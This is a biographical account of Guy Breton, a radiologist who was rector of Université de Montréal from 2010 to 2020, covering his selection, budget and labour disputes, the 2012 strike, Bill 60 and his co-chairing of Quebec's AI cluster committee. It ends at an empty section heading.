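# Guy Breton: radiologist and rector of Université de Montréal, 2010–2020

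## From radiology to the rector's office, 1974–2010

Guy Breton, born in Saint-Hyacinthe, Quebec, in 1950, is a Canadian radiologist and academic administrator. From 1 June 2010 to 31 May 2020 he was the eleventh rector of Université de Montréal (UdeM), a large French-language research university. He specialized in medical imaging, not computer science, and he matters to the history of artificial intelligence in Montreal because he was rector. During his term, UdeM and the Quebec government made AI a priority, he co-chaired the committee that planned the province's AI cluster, and UdeM launched the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. The AI research began before his term. In October 2009, while UdeM was still looking for its next rector, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio won a prize from the French-language science association Acfas, according to APRUM's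 *Nouvelles du 17 novembre 2009* (2009), a newsletter of UdeM's retired professors.

### What a rector is and how UdeM chooses one

A rector is the chief executive of a French-language university in Quebec, equivalent to the president of an English-language one. At English-language universities in Canada, almost nobody outside the hiring committee learns who the candidates were. Charbonneau (2009), in *A very public process for choosing a president*, described in the magazine *University Affairs* how UdeM instead published the names and held a debate and a vote. He was not convinced that this was better, since good people might stay away rather than risk an embarrassing rejection in front of their colleagues. He also noted that French-language universities seldom hire a rector from outside, while English-language ones seldom promote from within.

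At UdeM, the University Assembly (Assemblée universitaire), a deliberative body roughly like a senate, runs the consultation on a new rector. The University Council (Conseil de l'Université), the governing board, makes the appointment. In December 2009, André Brassard, a retired professor of education, described the Council's make-up for APRUM. It had 20 to 24 members. The Assembly filled five seats, at most a quarter of the total. The Quebec government named eight members on the Council's own recommendation, the archdiocese named two, and the rector had a seat. The Council chose two more members after consulting graduates and another two after consulting student associations, and it could add up to four others by a three-quarters vote.

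Jacques St-Pierre, president of the retired professors' association (APRUM), described how a rector is selected in the association's June 2009 bulletin. The Assembly picks an eleven-member consultation committee, which sets the criteria for the post and gathers names from Assembly members and a recruitment firm. The committee invites those people to take part in stages that include a public debate. The Assembly then holds a *scrutin indicatif*, or straw poll. The committee then hears anyone who wants to speak to it, interviews the candidates individually, deliberates only on the names from the poll, and reports to the Council.

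Under UdeM's charter, the Council can appoint someone the committee did not recommend. In March 2009, members of the Assembly and two delegates of the Council argued vigorously over that power.

### Training and medical career

Breton earned a bachelor of arts at the Séminaire de Saint-Hyacinthe and, in 1974, a medical degree at the Université de Sherbrooke. He then specialized at English-speaking institutions in Montreal, with a residency in diagnostic radiology at McGill University followed by a fellowship in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine, at the Montreal Neurological Institute and Hospital.

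In 1979 he joined UdeM's Department of Radiology, Radio-Oncology and Nuclear Medicine. He became a full professor in 1994 and head of the department in 1996. For much of that time he was a researcher and a clinical professor, according to the Ordre national du Québec's *Les récipiendaires 2020*; a clinical professor teaches students and residents in the hospital while looking after patients. The Governor General of Canada's *Dr. Guy Breton*, the citation for his Order of Canada, describes him as an "agent of change" in radiology at UdeM and in the use of staff and technology there. Citations for honours are written to praise, and this one gives no example of the changes he made.

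His first large management job was outside the university. From 1987 to 1997 he was president of the Association des radiologistes du Québec, the professional association of the province's radiologists, and negotiated budgets on behalf of nearly 500 members. During his presidency he became a full professor and, for about a year, also ran the department. In 2009 he received the Albert Jutras Prize. The association published the award statement on its website, but *Dr. Guy Breton*, in the academic directory ScholarLink, attributes the prize to the Canadian French Radiology Society.

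Breton also helped to create the Quebec Breast Cancer Screening Program, which offers mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to women who have no symptoms. The Governor General's citation mentions the programme right after his presidency of the association. The two may well be connected, since mass screening depends on radiologists who can read very large numbers of images to a common standard. "Helped create" is vague, however, and could mean anything from sitting on a committee to leading the negotiations.

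According to his ScholarLink biography, Breton wrote or co-wrote about a hundred scientific publications, took part in more than thirty research projects, and developed several minimally invasive techniques of imaging and intervention. In such procedures, a radiologist guides a needle or fine tube by watching the image, so the patient avoids open surgery. A hundred papers over three decades is a respectable output for a doctor who also treated patients and had administrative duties. But the biography is undated and names none of the papers, so the figure is best taken as approximate.

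The other major project of Breton's medical career was planning a new home for the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal (CHUM), UdeM's main teaching hospital. ScholarLink lists him as director of planning and as vice-president of the company responsible for carrying out the project. A hospital planner in that position has to decide, years before construction, which services the building will house and how much space and equipment each will need. ScholarLink dates the planning post "from 2010", but Breton became rector in June of that year, so the date is probably a garbled version of "CHUM 2010", the name of an early form of the project. The Ordre national du Québec credits him with a "rôle déterminant" (decisive role) in both planning and building. His work before he became rector must have been mainly planning, because as late as September 2008 Le Devoir's *Où est passé l'enthousiasme?*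 (2008) described the new hospital as a prospect with an "avenir indéfini" (undefined future).

Breton rose to executive vice-dean of the Faculty of Medicine. ScholarLink gives the title but no dates. He most likely left the post in 2006, when he moved to the central administration, and he had left it by September 2009, when a list of candidates in APRUM's *Nouvelles du 10 septembre 2009* (2009) gave Denis L. Roy the same title. Jean Rouleau, a cardiologist, was dean when Breton moved and was still in office at the end of 2009.

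### Executive vice-rector, 2006–2010

Breton went to work for the rector, Luc Vinet, a theoretical physicist. Vinet had returned to UdeM in 2005 after six years as provost of McGill, as the McGill Reporter's *Vinet crosses the mountain* (2005) recounted. On 25 September 2006 the University Council appointed Breton executive vice-rector, a new post. St-Pierre told members in APRUM's *Nouvelles du 30 janvier 2007* (2007) that the post filled the gap left by a vacant vice-rectorship for administration, and that the Council defined its responsibilities as part of the appointment.

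Vinet's team changed again three months later. On 1 January 2007 Jacques Frémont, the vice-rector for international affairs, became provost and vice-rector for academic affairs, the senior academic post below the rector. St-Pierre hoped that the university would now deal with its business more promptly, and he was encouraged that Breton and Frémont seemed determined to work closely together. The two men ran much of UdeM together for the next three years, then became rivals for the same job.

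### The selection of 2009–2010

On 12 January 2009 Vinet announced that he would not seek a second term. In April the Council circulated a paper on what the next rector would face, which listed four strategic goals: the university's funding, a revision of its programmes, the next fundraising campaign, and a science building on a former rail yard in Outremont. Three of the four concerned money or construction, which gave the Council reason to favour an administrator who had negotiated budgets and planned a hospital.

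The committee, led by the law professor Pierre Trudel, published eleven names at the end of August. Seven worked at UdeM and four elsewhere; two were women. Nine took part in the debate on 16 September, and the Assembly held its straw poll five days later. Each voter could rank three people, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. APRUM's *Nouvelles du 15 octobre 2009* (2009) printed the results.

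| Candidate | Post in September 2009 | 1st choices | 2nd | 3rd | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Renaud | Professor, Faculty of Arts and Sciences, UdeM | 31 | 9 | 6 | 117 |
| Jacques Frémont | Provost, UdeM | 22 | 8 | 8 | 90 |
| Richard Marceau | Provost, Ontario Institute of Technology | 9 | 23 | 7 | 80 |
| Guy Breton | Executive vice-rector, UdeM | 9 | 10 | 8 | 55 |
| Mireille Mathieu | Vice-rector for international relations, UdeM | 6 | 10 | 11 | 49 |
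| Pierre Coulombe | President, National Research Council of Canada | 0 | 7 | 25 | 39 |
| Denis L. Roy | Executive vice-dean of medicine, UdeM | 8 | 5 | 3 | 37 |
| Gérard Boismenu | Dean of arts and sciences, UdeM | 5 | 3 | 6 | 27 |

Two other people, whom the newsletter did not name, received eight and three points. Breton came fourth. He received nine of the 90 first choices, and fewer than a third of the voters ranked him at all, compared with just over half for Renaud.

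The council of the retired professors' association then asked its vice-president, Jacques Boucher, to draft a brief to the consultation committee. In the brief, the association urged a choice between Renaud and Frémont. It dismissed Marceau's third place as a protest against UdeM's management at the time, helped by tactical voting. It acknowledged the "great value" of the candidates ranked fourth and below, including Breton, but held that they had too little support to deserve serious consideration. The hearing on 1 October was scheduled for fifteen minutes but lasted thirty-five. Some questioners argued that there were good candidates further down the list. The association's delegates answered that it would be unwise to choose a rector without significant backing.

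In November the committee interviewed the candidates, and the Council's governance committee took part in the assessment. Trudel's committee then recommended Breton, Frémont and Renaud. It kept the Assembly's two favourites but moved Breton up into Marceau's place. The Council, under its chancellor, Louise Roy, deliberated for five days in what Boucher called a "conclave" and chose Breton unanimously. UdeM announced the result on 23 February 2010.

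The Council chose Breton from the candidates in the report, although it had the power to go outside it. It passed over both of the people the Assembly had clearly preferred, one of whom had more than twice Breton's points. This was bound to cause resentment, but it was within the rules, since the poll was only a consultation and the committee had heard witnesses and questioned the candidates in the months since.

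SGPUM, the union of UdeM's professors, called the appointment a "désastre pour l'Université". The union would have further disputes with Breton when he was rector. Boucher quoted the phrase in APRUM's *Nouvelles du 10 mars 2010* (2010) and disagreed with it, stressing that he spoke for himself and not for the association. He disagreed even though he thought that either Frémont or Renaud would have made an excellent rector. Frémont was an old friend and former colleague from the Faculty of Law, and Boucher had worked with Renaud as dean of graduate studies.

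But Boucher had also worked with Breton, and had watched him handle difficult files that called for vision and courage. He praised Breton's ability to listen and his command of the files, and wrote that Breton and Frémont had "held the fort" through some particularly hard years. He conceded what was probably the critics' best point, that Breton was mainly a manager, not a "scholar" (Boucher used the English word). Given UdeM's enormous financial difficulties, he understood why the Council had wanted a manager and could not blame it. He also rejected the view that anyone who had served as executive vice-rector was unfit to become rector. He thought the real disaster would be an open fight that threw the university back into the crisis of the previous five years.

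Boucher's case is reasonable, and it carries more weight because his own candidates had lost, but it has a weakness. He reminded readers that the association's delegates had counted Breton among the other candidates of great value, but he didn't mention that the same delegates, using a brief he had drafted, had told the committee that people so far down the poll lacked the support to govern. Breton had since won the Council's unanimous vote, but nothing in Boucher's letter suggests that he had won the Assembly's. Boucher more or less admitted this when he closed by begging colleagues to rally behind the new rector.

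On 24 February, the day after Breton's appointment was announced, UdeM's lecturers began a strike that lasted a little over six weeks. On 27 April, Breton presented his six vice-rectors, three women and three men, most of them UdeM professors. Joseph Hubert, who had been one of the eleven names, stayed on in charge of research and took over international relations. Hélène David, a psychologist, took over academic affairs, which had been Frémont's post. The team had no executive vice-rector. In APRUM's June bulletin (2010), St-Pierre appealed for full support for the new team. He asked colleagues not to restart old battles and to let time soften the "traumatismes" of the appointment, but said the university would still need a proper debate about them later.

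## Running the university, 2010–2020

When Breton took office on 1 June 2010, the campus was crowded, the University Assembly had preferred other candidates, and UdeM had not balanced its budget since 2005. He had been executive vice-rector for most of that time.

### Budget, enrolment and the Laval campus

Université de Montréal's *Rector's Report 2010-2011*, a promotional document that the university's communications office published in January 2012, covers Breton's first year. Its main financial claim is that UdeM had balanced its budget for the first time since 2005, a year sooner than expected. "Sooner than expected" implies that a recovery plan already existed, so some of the credit probably belongs to the previous administration. According to the report, UdeM had also renewed almost all its collective agreements and made the salary adjustments that Quebec's pay equity law required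 for nearly 2,900 employees, most of them women.

Enrolment at UdeM rose by 3% in a year to 61,253 students in the fall of 2010, about 16,000 more than twelve years earlier. About 35% of its students came from Laval, just north of Montreal, and the suburbs beyond. In the fall of 2011, UdeM opened a campus in Laval for 2,000 students. Unlike its other satellite campuses, this one offered complete bachelor's and master's programmes, in fields related to health, education and social services. UdeM expected enrolment growth to cover the campus's whole cost. That depended mainly on the 600 students who were new to the university, since many of the other 1,400 would presumably have studied at UdeM anyway.

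Breton also set targets for 2015: 75 more professorships, 20% more international students and a 6% rise in the graduation rate for bachelor's degrees. He wanted UdeM to rank first in Quebec for research, which it already did by volume.

UdeM had few ways of raising money. The Quebec government's operating grant supplied 74% of its income, while tuition and admission fees brought in C$94.3 million, or 16%. Salaries took up 76% of spending. In his introduction to the report, Breton argued for "a reasonable increase in tuition fees" as part of a package that included better student loans and bursaries, new tax rules for donations to universities and steadier support for research, which he said had "the great value of appealing to all players". He wrote that Quebec would need graduates to replace the baby boomers who were about to retire.

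Breton gave no figure for "reasonable". Based on UdeM's reported income, a 10% rise in fees would have brought in about C$9 million a year, or 1.6% of its total income. Only a steep increase would have changed the university's finances much, and students were unlikely to welcome one.

### The 2012 student strike and the police on campus

The Quebec government had already decided to raise fees. By 13 February 2012, a month after Breton's report came out, most student associations in the province were on strike. On 22 March, the day of a huge march in Montreal, close to 310,000 of Quebec's 400,000 students were on strike, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quebec Student Protest of 2012*.

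A student association that votes to strike, or boycott classes, expects the university to treat the vote as binding. UdeM refused, and FAÉCUM, the federation of student associations on its campus, blamed that refusal for a series of clashes in the spring. The most serious confrontation came on 27 and 28 August, when classes resumed. About fifty students tried to enforce their strike votes inside the university, and the administration called the police.

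FAÉCUM counted 20 patrol vehicles and several city buses and riot vehicles, The McGill Daily's *Tensions flare at UdeM* reported. On 28 August protesters clashed with guards in a classroom building, and police arrested eleven people. Ten faced assault charges, and police released the eleventh without charge, according to Campus Safety's *Police Arrest 11 at Montreal Campus Protest* (2012). The lecturers' union also condemned the deployment as excessive and asked for an inquiry in FNEEQ-CSN's *Des interventions policières inadmissibles* (2012).

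A spokesman, Mathieu Filion, defended the decision to La Presse, calling it "a difficult one" and saying that the university had acted to keep students safe and wanted them back in class. He conceded that it was hard to tell whether the police had calmed things down.

After the riot police arrived, the administration and FAÉCUM's executive worked out a compromise, and UdeM suspended the disputed classes until the provincial election a week later. Only about 1,628 students were still on strike, in art history, anthropology, film studies, East Asian studies and comparative literature. Since the university was able to suspend so few classes after the arrests, it could probably have done so before them. This seems a better argument against the administration than the one FAÉCUM made at the time. Its *Crisis at the UdeM* (2012) compared UdeM unfavourably with Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM),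 crediting UQAM with an orderly return to class. But The McGill Daily reported that same week that protesters had disrupted classes at UQAM and that administrators there had filed a complaint with the police.

Seventeen UdeM student associations called for Breton's resignation in a letter to Le Devoir in late August, as Erin Hudson reported in the student newspaper The Sheaf. FAÉCUM's congress voted to make the same demand on 10 October, and its executive confronted Breton at the University Assembly five days later. In its statement afterwards, FAÉCUM (2012) held the rector personally responsible for decisions that had brought the riot squad to campus, but it did not report his answer. On 27 November FAÉCUM called a demonstration outside the Roger-Gaudry building to repeat the demand, but Breton remained rector.

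His administration responded differently to a later round of student protests, against austerity. It did not seek court injunctions or call the police, and it held talks with the campus unions. The professors' union, SGPUM, seldom praised Breton, but in *Le dialogue plutôt que la force* it called this a wise decision and wrote that the "disastrous" experience of 2012 had finally been of some use.

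The Parti Québécois won the September 2012 election and cancelled the tuition increase, so UdeM would not get the extra revenue despite having been through the conflict over it.

### Bill 60 and the comparison with Franco's Spain

In November 2013, the new government tabled Bill 60, a proposed charter of secularism. It would have barred all public employees, including professors, from wearing "conspicuous" religious symbols at work, such as hijabs, kippas, turbans and large crosses. Students could still have worn them unless they also worked for the university as lecturers or research assistants.

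UdeM responded by searching twenty years of human-resources files and found no conflict over religious accommodation, Ingrid Peritz reported in December 2013 in *Signs of revolt mount as French universities reject secular charter*. The minister responsible, Bernard Drainville, had justified the bill by citing a "crisis" over such accommodations. The university concluded that the bill served no purpose, but said it was not taking a formal position against it. Breton said only that the bill "doesn't correspond to our needs" when he spoke on Radio-Canada, according to The Link.

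By February he was blunter. *Quebec's charter of values worries members of the university community* (Lambert-Chan, 2014) quoted him as supporting religious neutrality and equality between men and women but finding a ban on symbols "pointless". If the government asked him to dismiss a professor for wearing a kippa, he would look into contesting it, "because the university is not an arm of the government". The UdeM sociologist Guy Rocher disagreed, arguing that professors already accepted that they were not free to display their political or religious convictions, and that the bill limited the expression of faith at a university, not faith itself. SGPUM declined to take a side.

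Breton testified before a committee of the National Assembly on 7 February 2014. He said that the university employed 10,000 people and had never received a grievance about religious signs. He added that the charter would hurt recruitment, and that UdeM wanted "more diversity on our campus, not less". Drainville called this a "false premise" and said he was astonished, according to Global News' *Charter hearings hear from Université de Montréal, former Supreme Court judge*. Breton gave good evidence that the charter was not needed, since two decades without a grievance at an employer of that size are hard to reconcile with a crisis. He offered less support for his prediction about recruitment.

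Four days later, students criticized him again. FAÉCUM (2014) denounced him for linking Quebec society, at the hearing, with Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain. It called the comparison odious and said he had exceeded the mandate the University Assembly had given him. FAÉCUM did not quote his words, and Global News reported on the same hearing without mentioning Franco, so it is unclear whether Breton likened Quebec to Franco's Spain or, less insultingly, used Spain as a warning about where such a law might lead.

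The incident came at an awkward time for Breton, who was seeking a second term. FAÉCUM used it to renew its demand that the whole university community, not the University Council, choose the rector. The demand failed, and Breton got his second term. The committee studying Bill 60 held its last hearing on 20 February, according to the National Assembly of Quebec's *Projet de loi n° 60*, and the bill died when the government called an election in March.

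### Cuts and professors' pay

With the tuition increase gone, UdeM depended even more on the provincial grant, which successive governments reduced. In the *Déclaration des chefs d'établissement universitaire*, the heads of Quebec's universities protested against C$250 million in cuts over two years. They said that for fifteen years their universities had received less teaching funding per student than those elsewhere in Canada. The Liberal government of Philippe Couillard later demanded another C$200 million in cuts from higher education.

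Breton explained the effect of reduced funding to Le Devoir (2015) by comparing himself to a baker who has to make a hundred strawberry tarts with fewer strawberries, and so makes smaller tarts. He said he could live with a stable 15% less than the rest of Canada, but his shipments of strawberries kept shrinking. He also said that nobody would convince him that UdeM could train doctors, dentists and historians equally well on half the revenue available elsewhere. "Half" was probably rhetoric, since it implies a much larger gap than 15%.

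Others were less alarmed. Anne-Marie Gingras, a political scientist at UQAM, told the newspaper that the unions were exaggerating and that cuts were a chance to eliminate duplicate courses. Jean-Pierre Proulx, a retired education scholar and former journalist, recalled that an earlier UdeM rector, Paul Lacoste, had warned in the early 1980s that any further drop in funding would endanger the quality of teaching. Governments might discount such warnings because they had heard them before, though this doesn't prove Breton wrong. Breton suspected that officials listened to him but didn't understand what he was saying.

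A shortage of money also led Breton into a quarrel with his own professors. In "La bataille de Guy Breton", a column published in La Presse on 25 October 2014, he said he would like his best teachers to teach more and his best researchers to do more research, but that collective agreements prevented it. He said McGill could more easily pay higher salaries to stars in finance or genomics because it had no professors' union, whereas a computer scientist and a historian at UdeM earned about the same. The columnist also reported his view that productivity could improve if each professor taught more courses.

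SGPUM's president, Jean Portugais, replied two days later in the union's *Le recteur Breton s'en prendrait-il aux professeurs et à leur syndicat?* (2014). He wrote that studies had found professors already worked 50 to 57 hours a week on average, and that UdeM had 39.5 full-time students for every full-time professor, the highest ratio of any large Canadian university. Breton himself had signed a contract in 2010 that abolished a special pay scale for professors who were physicians and put all professors on a single scale. Portugais also objected that the interview came during contract negotiations in which the administration had refused for months to make a salary offer.

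Portugais had a strong case on workload and timing. He went too far in writing that Breton wished UdeM had no professors' union, since the remarks he quoted amount to a complaint that union contracts made it harder to pay star salaries. But Breton and the union did disagree about pay. Breton wanted to compete for people in fields where other employers paid more, while the union was defending a pay structure, about forty years old, that treated all disciplines alike.

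In December 2019, six months before Breton left office, rectors across Quebec were again jointly complaining about underfunding, according to Université Laval's *L'avenir du Québec et les universités* (2019).

### The dispute over the university's structure

Early in his second term, Breton began consultations on an "institutional transformation", a reorganization of UdeM. On 11 March 2016, a coalition of campus unions and associations met him to object. The coalition's statement, *La CASUM exige du recteur de prendre le temps de la réflexion* (SGPUM, 2016), called the timetable rushed and complained that nobody had clearly diagnosed the problems the reorganization was supposed to solve. The coalition wanted up to a year for the work and a vote in the University Assembly on how the consultation would proceed. Breton had not given his answer by the end of the meeting. The complaint about the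 missing diagnosis is the more serious one, because an administration that can fairly easily extend a deadline will still have trouble defending a reorganization if it has not identified the problems.

A related dispute arose over UdeM's charter, the provincial law that defines its governing bodies. The university argued that the charter, which dated from 1967, had hardly changed while the university and Quebec society had. Alexandre Chabot, UdeM's secretary general, made this argument to retired professors in a February 2018 talk announced in APRUM's *La charte de l'Université de Montréal* (2018). By then, a member of the National Assembly had introduced the proposed changes to the charter as Bill 234.

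The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), a national federation of academic staff, testified against the bill that same month. CAUT (2018) accused the administration of using modernization as a pretext to end collegial government and change professors' working conditions without bargaining. The bill would end the University Assembly's authority over discipline. Under the old charter, a committee of three professors judged complaints of harassment or sexual misconduct against their colleagues.

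On this question the students sided with the administration. The student federation, FAÉCUM, argued in *Il est temps que «des chums cessent de juger des chums»* (roughly, "it's time that buddies stopped judging buddies") that SGPUM was really defending the privilege of professors to be judged only by other professors. Students had a seat on the discipline committee until 2015, when SGPUM removed them after a two-year legal campaign. FAÉCUM, which had demonstrated for Breton's resignation five years earlier, also accused the union of half-truths and occasional lies.

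FAÉCUM argues persuasively about misconduct cases but does not answer CAUT, because a legislature could put outsiders on a discipline committee without reducing professors' role in the rest of the university's governance. The changes became law in 2018. The text from Publications du Québec includes a new definition of an independent director that excludes anyone who has worked for the university in the previous three years.

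### The MIL campus, agreements abroad and the end of the term

The largest construction project of Breton's rectorship was the Outremont science building, which the Council had wanted before it appointed him. Université de Montréal described it in Breton's first report as its most ambitious project. The university wanted to bring the science departments together in one building, make room for more students and revive a former industrial district. Building in Outremont would also let it keep its promise not to put up any more large buildings on Mount Royal's green spaces.

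The Outremont site became the MIL campus, and its science complex opened in September 2019. Breton directed this first phase, according to the Ordre national du Québec. He had hoped to add 75,000 square metres to the university's space by 2016–2017. If most of that was to come from Outremont, the project ran two or three years late.

Breton also signed "major agreements with universities around the world", according to a citation from the Governor General of Canada that doesn't identify any of them. UdeM already had cooperative agreements with institutions in 90 countries after his first year, so he must have inherited most of that network. In 2019 the Conseil supérieur de la langue française, a Quebec advisory body on the French language, gave him the Ordre des francophones d'Amérique, partly for promoting research and science in French.

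The education minister, Jean-François Roberge, mentioned that award on 27 February 2020, when he welcomed Daniel Jutras's appointment as the next rector. He also thanked Breton for a long and fruitful career and put UdeM's enrolment at more than 67,000 (Cabinet du ministre de l'Éducation et de l'Enseignement supérieur, *Le ministre Roberge souligne la nomination de M. Daniel Jutras*, 2020). Enrolment was about a tenth higher than in 2010, if the two figures cover the same institutions. Jutras took over on 1 June 2020 for a five-year term.

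### State honours

Breton became a Member of the Order of Canada on 8 May 2014 and received the insignia a year later. The Governor General honoured him for his contributions to medical radiology and to higher education as an administrator, and praised him for promoting UdeM "on the world stage". The citation does not mention AI, but Quebec did not set up the AI committee that Breton co-chaired until 2017.

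Quebec made him an officer of the Ordre national du Québec in its 2020 class. Because of the pandemic, the province held the ceremony on 22 June 2021 and, for the first time, online, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Cérémonie de remise des insignes 2021* (2021). The Ordre credits him with a strong contribution to UdeM's growth and worldwide recognition, and praises his direction of the science complex and his work on the CHUM. Its citation does not mention AI either. The omission is more noticeable in 2021, although the citation is only five sentences long.

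## How AI became a priority of the university and the province

The report on Breton's first year as rector listed artificial intelligence among many subjects studied at Université de Montréal and included a press clipping about a new research chair in AI. By September 2016, AI had brought the campus the largest grant in its history. In May 2017, the Quebec government put Breton and a businessman in charge of planning an AI industry for the province.

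### Bengio's laboratory and the Ubisoft chair

Yoshua Bengio had taught computer science at UdeM since 1993, according to Justicia's *Yoshua Bengio*. He worked on deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple connected units learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning took a long time to catch on. *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, a critical study of the province's AI policy by Colleret and Gingras (2020), dates its wider adoption to the mid-2000s, when many researchers began to build on the techniques of Bengio and his colleagues Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

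On 15 March 2011 the video-game company Ubisoft promised C$200,000 a year for five years to support Bengio's AI research chair, alongside NSERC, the federal research council for science and engineering. About 30 students and researchers would work with Ubisoft's production teams on games that adapt to each player. In the announcement, published in Village Gamer as *Ubisoft Montreal To Support AI Research Chair* (2011), Breton thanked the partners for supporting "our community's unique scientific vitality and creativity", praise that was not specific to AI. The work had begun before he became rector. Bengio said that his team had been working with Ubisoft for more than two years, and NSERC's president called this the chair's second term.

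### IVADO and its grants

Much larger sums went to IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorization, which UdeM founded with the business school HEC Montréal and the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal. On 6 September 2016 the federal government awarded UdeM C$93,562,000 over seven years for IVADO's project on deep learning and optimization. It was the second-largest of 13 awards that day, C$170,000 less than the one for ocean research at Dalhousie University, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund* (2016).

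HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016) put IVADO's total budget at C$234.1 million. Industrial partners had committed C$110.4 million, nearly half the total, and the three schools were contributing C$30.1 million. The Quebec government granted IVADO another C$14.9 million, which HEC Montréal did not count in the 2016 total. The province mentioned this grant in May 2017 without giving its date.

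Breton had an indirect part in this. In 2016 he chaired the U15, an association of 15 large Canadian research universities, and on the day of the awards he said the association was "proud to have been the catalyst" for the federal fund (U15, 2016). The fund dated from 2014, and it is unclear from the statement how much of the persuading Breton did himself. Panels of international experts assessed the applications, and a separate board recommended the winners. Polytechnique Montréal named Bengio as the project's leader. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists Marie-Josée Hébert, UdeM's vice-rector for research, as the recipient of one C$28.1 million portion.

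Companies then began to invest too. In November 2016 Google announced C$4.5 million over three years for AI research in Montreal. It also announced a laboratory there, led by Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's. Google credited the city's success partly to "substantial government funding" for IVADO. Microsoft, which had just bought the Montreal startup Maluuba, promised UdeM C$6 million and McGill C$1 million over five years.

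Savoie Dansereau's master's thesis at HEC Montréal, *L'analyse des conditions d'émergence et du développement des grappes industrielles* (2018), traced the origins of Montreal's AI cluster through public documents and interviews with companies, research centres and support organizations. She concluded that the cluster grew out of an industry the city had built over the previous 20 years, and that its recent rise depended partly on cooperative governments. The order of events fits this conclusion, since the provincial plan came after the laboratory, the federal grant and the first foreign investments.

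### The AI steering committee

Premier Philippe Couillard announced the committee on 15 May 2017. Breton's co-chair, Pierre Boivin, ran Claridge, the Bronfman family's private investment company. Boivin had been pressing for such a policy, though there is no record of a comparable campaign by Breton. Boivin sat on a council of business leaders that promoted AI to the Quebec government, and in March 2017 Claridge had called for heavy public investment in AI.

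The government asked the committee to help define a Quebec "vision" of AI and to produce a strategic plan to encourage AI research, operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), new companies and the use of AI throughout Quebec. The province had already set aside C$100 million over five years in its budget to create and develop the cluster. The committee's job was to advise, but the McGill Reporter's *Silicon Valley on the St. Lawrence River?* (2017) mistakenly reported that it had received this money. The article also said the committee would assess the ethical and social effects of AI, a task the government's announcement did not mention.

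CNW's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017) lists the 12 members. Seven came from business, including the software company Coveo, the venture-capital firm iNovia and the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which manages public pension funds. Five came from universities: Breton and Hébert from UdeM, and one each from HEC Montréal, Polytechnique and McGill. IVADO's founders therefore held four of the five academic seats, and the HEC member, Robert Gagné, chaired IVADO's board. Bengio attended as an observer, as did two assistant deputy ministers, the McGill computer scientist Doina Precup and IVADO's director. Université Laval, Concordia and UQAM had no representatives.

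At the launch, Breton said the project was generating great enthusiasm in universities and business. He said Quebec was lucky to be able to take part in a technological revolution and even to play a leading role in it. The government went further, describing the 150 or more deep-learning researchers and doctoral students at UdeM and McGill as the largest university concentration in the world. A day later, Montréal International's *$100M for AI development in Greater Montréal* (2017) made the same claim with a figure of 250.

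On 31 July, eleven business leaders wrote to Breton and the heads of five other Montreal institutions about the shortage of skilled workers. The signatories included executives at Ubisoft, Microsoft, the National Bank and Element AI, which Bengio had co-founded. They wanted a specialized bachelor's degree in AI and machine learning as quickly as possible, and introductory AI courses for students in every discipline. In the letter, the Chambre de commerce du Montréal métropolitain's *La croissance du secteur économique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2017), they argued that Montreal could become the "Silicon Valley" of AI but that competitors were already organizing to train people.

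The request for courses in every discipline was more ambitious, since it would have changed the education of students who did not plan to work in AI. The signatories were also asking public universities to train their future employees, though engineering and accounting firms have long made similar requests.

### The 2018 report and what came of it

The committee submitted its report on 27 May 2018, and the government presented it on 21 June. Gouvernement du Québec's *Rapport du Comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle* (2018) listed about a dozen main recommendations under five strategic directions. The largest known recommendation was to give C$80 million over five years to Mila, the institute Bengio had founded. The government was to pay C$65 million first and the other C$15 million only if Mila met agreed milestones. Mila had been an ordinary UdeM research centre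 until 2017, when UdeM, McGill, Polytechnique and HEC Montréal turned it into a non-profit organization.

The table lists the five directions alongside the main measures that followed. Most of the amounts come from Colleret and Gingras, and the rest come from Mila's *Un pôle mondial d’intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021), a brief for a provincial consultation on research policy.

| Direction in the report | What followed |
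|---|---|
| Secure the growth and future of the university research hub | Mila opened new premises in January 2019. Quebec budgeted C$32.5 million for it that March, out of the C$100 million promised in 2017. |
| Develop talent in digital sciences | Quebec budgeted C$12.5 million over five years for AI training and C$38 million to attract researchers. |
| Speed up the use of AI across the economy | Quebec budgeted C$65 million over five years for adoption by companies, and C$35 million for IVADO Labs, which helps industry apply AI. |
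| Establish an international centre of expertise on responsible AI and its effects on society | An international centre of expertise for the advancement of AI received C$15 million in Montreal in 2019. |
| Support the organizations that serve the sector | Forum IA Québec began work as a coordinating body for the sector. |

All five directions led to something, but not all of it resulted from the committee's work. IVADO Labs opened in October 2017, while the committee was still working. In March 2018, two months before the report, the provincial budget included C$60 million for Scale AI, a federally funded consortium that applies AI to supply chains. Most of the money in the table came from the next provincial government. The Coalition avenir Québec defeated Couillard's Liberals in October 2018 and announced more than C$329 million over five years for AI in its first budget. It had no political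 reason to protect its predecessor's plan, so the committee's advice, or at least the consensus behind it, evidently had support beyond one party.

The training measures differed somewhat from what business had asked for in 2017. Mila's brief mentions a graduate diploma and a master's degree as shorter routes into AI work for people who already have a degree. Forum IA Québec, which tries to unite the sector's organizations around common projects, later worked with a Montreal group of higher-education institutions to commission research on training, published in *Analyse comparative d’écosystèmes en IA* (De Marcellis-Warin, 2022).

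### Breton's posts in AI

Breton's only documented AI-related post was co-chairman of the steering committee. Colleret and Gingras listed the positions held by the committee's members and observers as of 10 June 2020. For Breton, they listed the rectorship, which had ended ten days earlier, the co-chairmanship, and seats on the boards of HEC Montréal and Polytechnique. He had no seat at Mila, IVADO Labs or Scale AI, and no AI company appears beside his name. No AI post from after his rectorship is known either, although nobody seems to have compiled a similar list for later years.

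Several of Breton's colleagues on the committee were much more involved than he was. Boivin became chairman of Mila's board in July 2017, two months after the committee began. Hébert was Mila's secretary, and Gagné sat on the board of IVADO Labs. Colleret and Gingras mapped the connections among 88 administrators and policy advisers in September 2019. Bengio had direct links to 77 of them, Boivin ranked sixth, and Breton was not in the top ten.

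### The charge of hype

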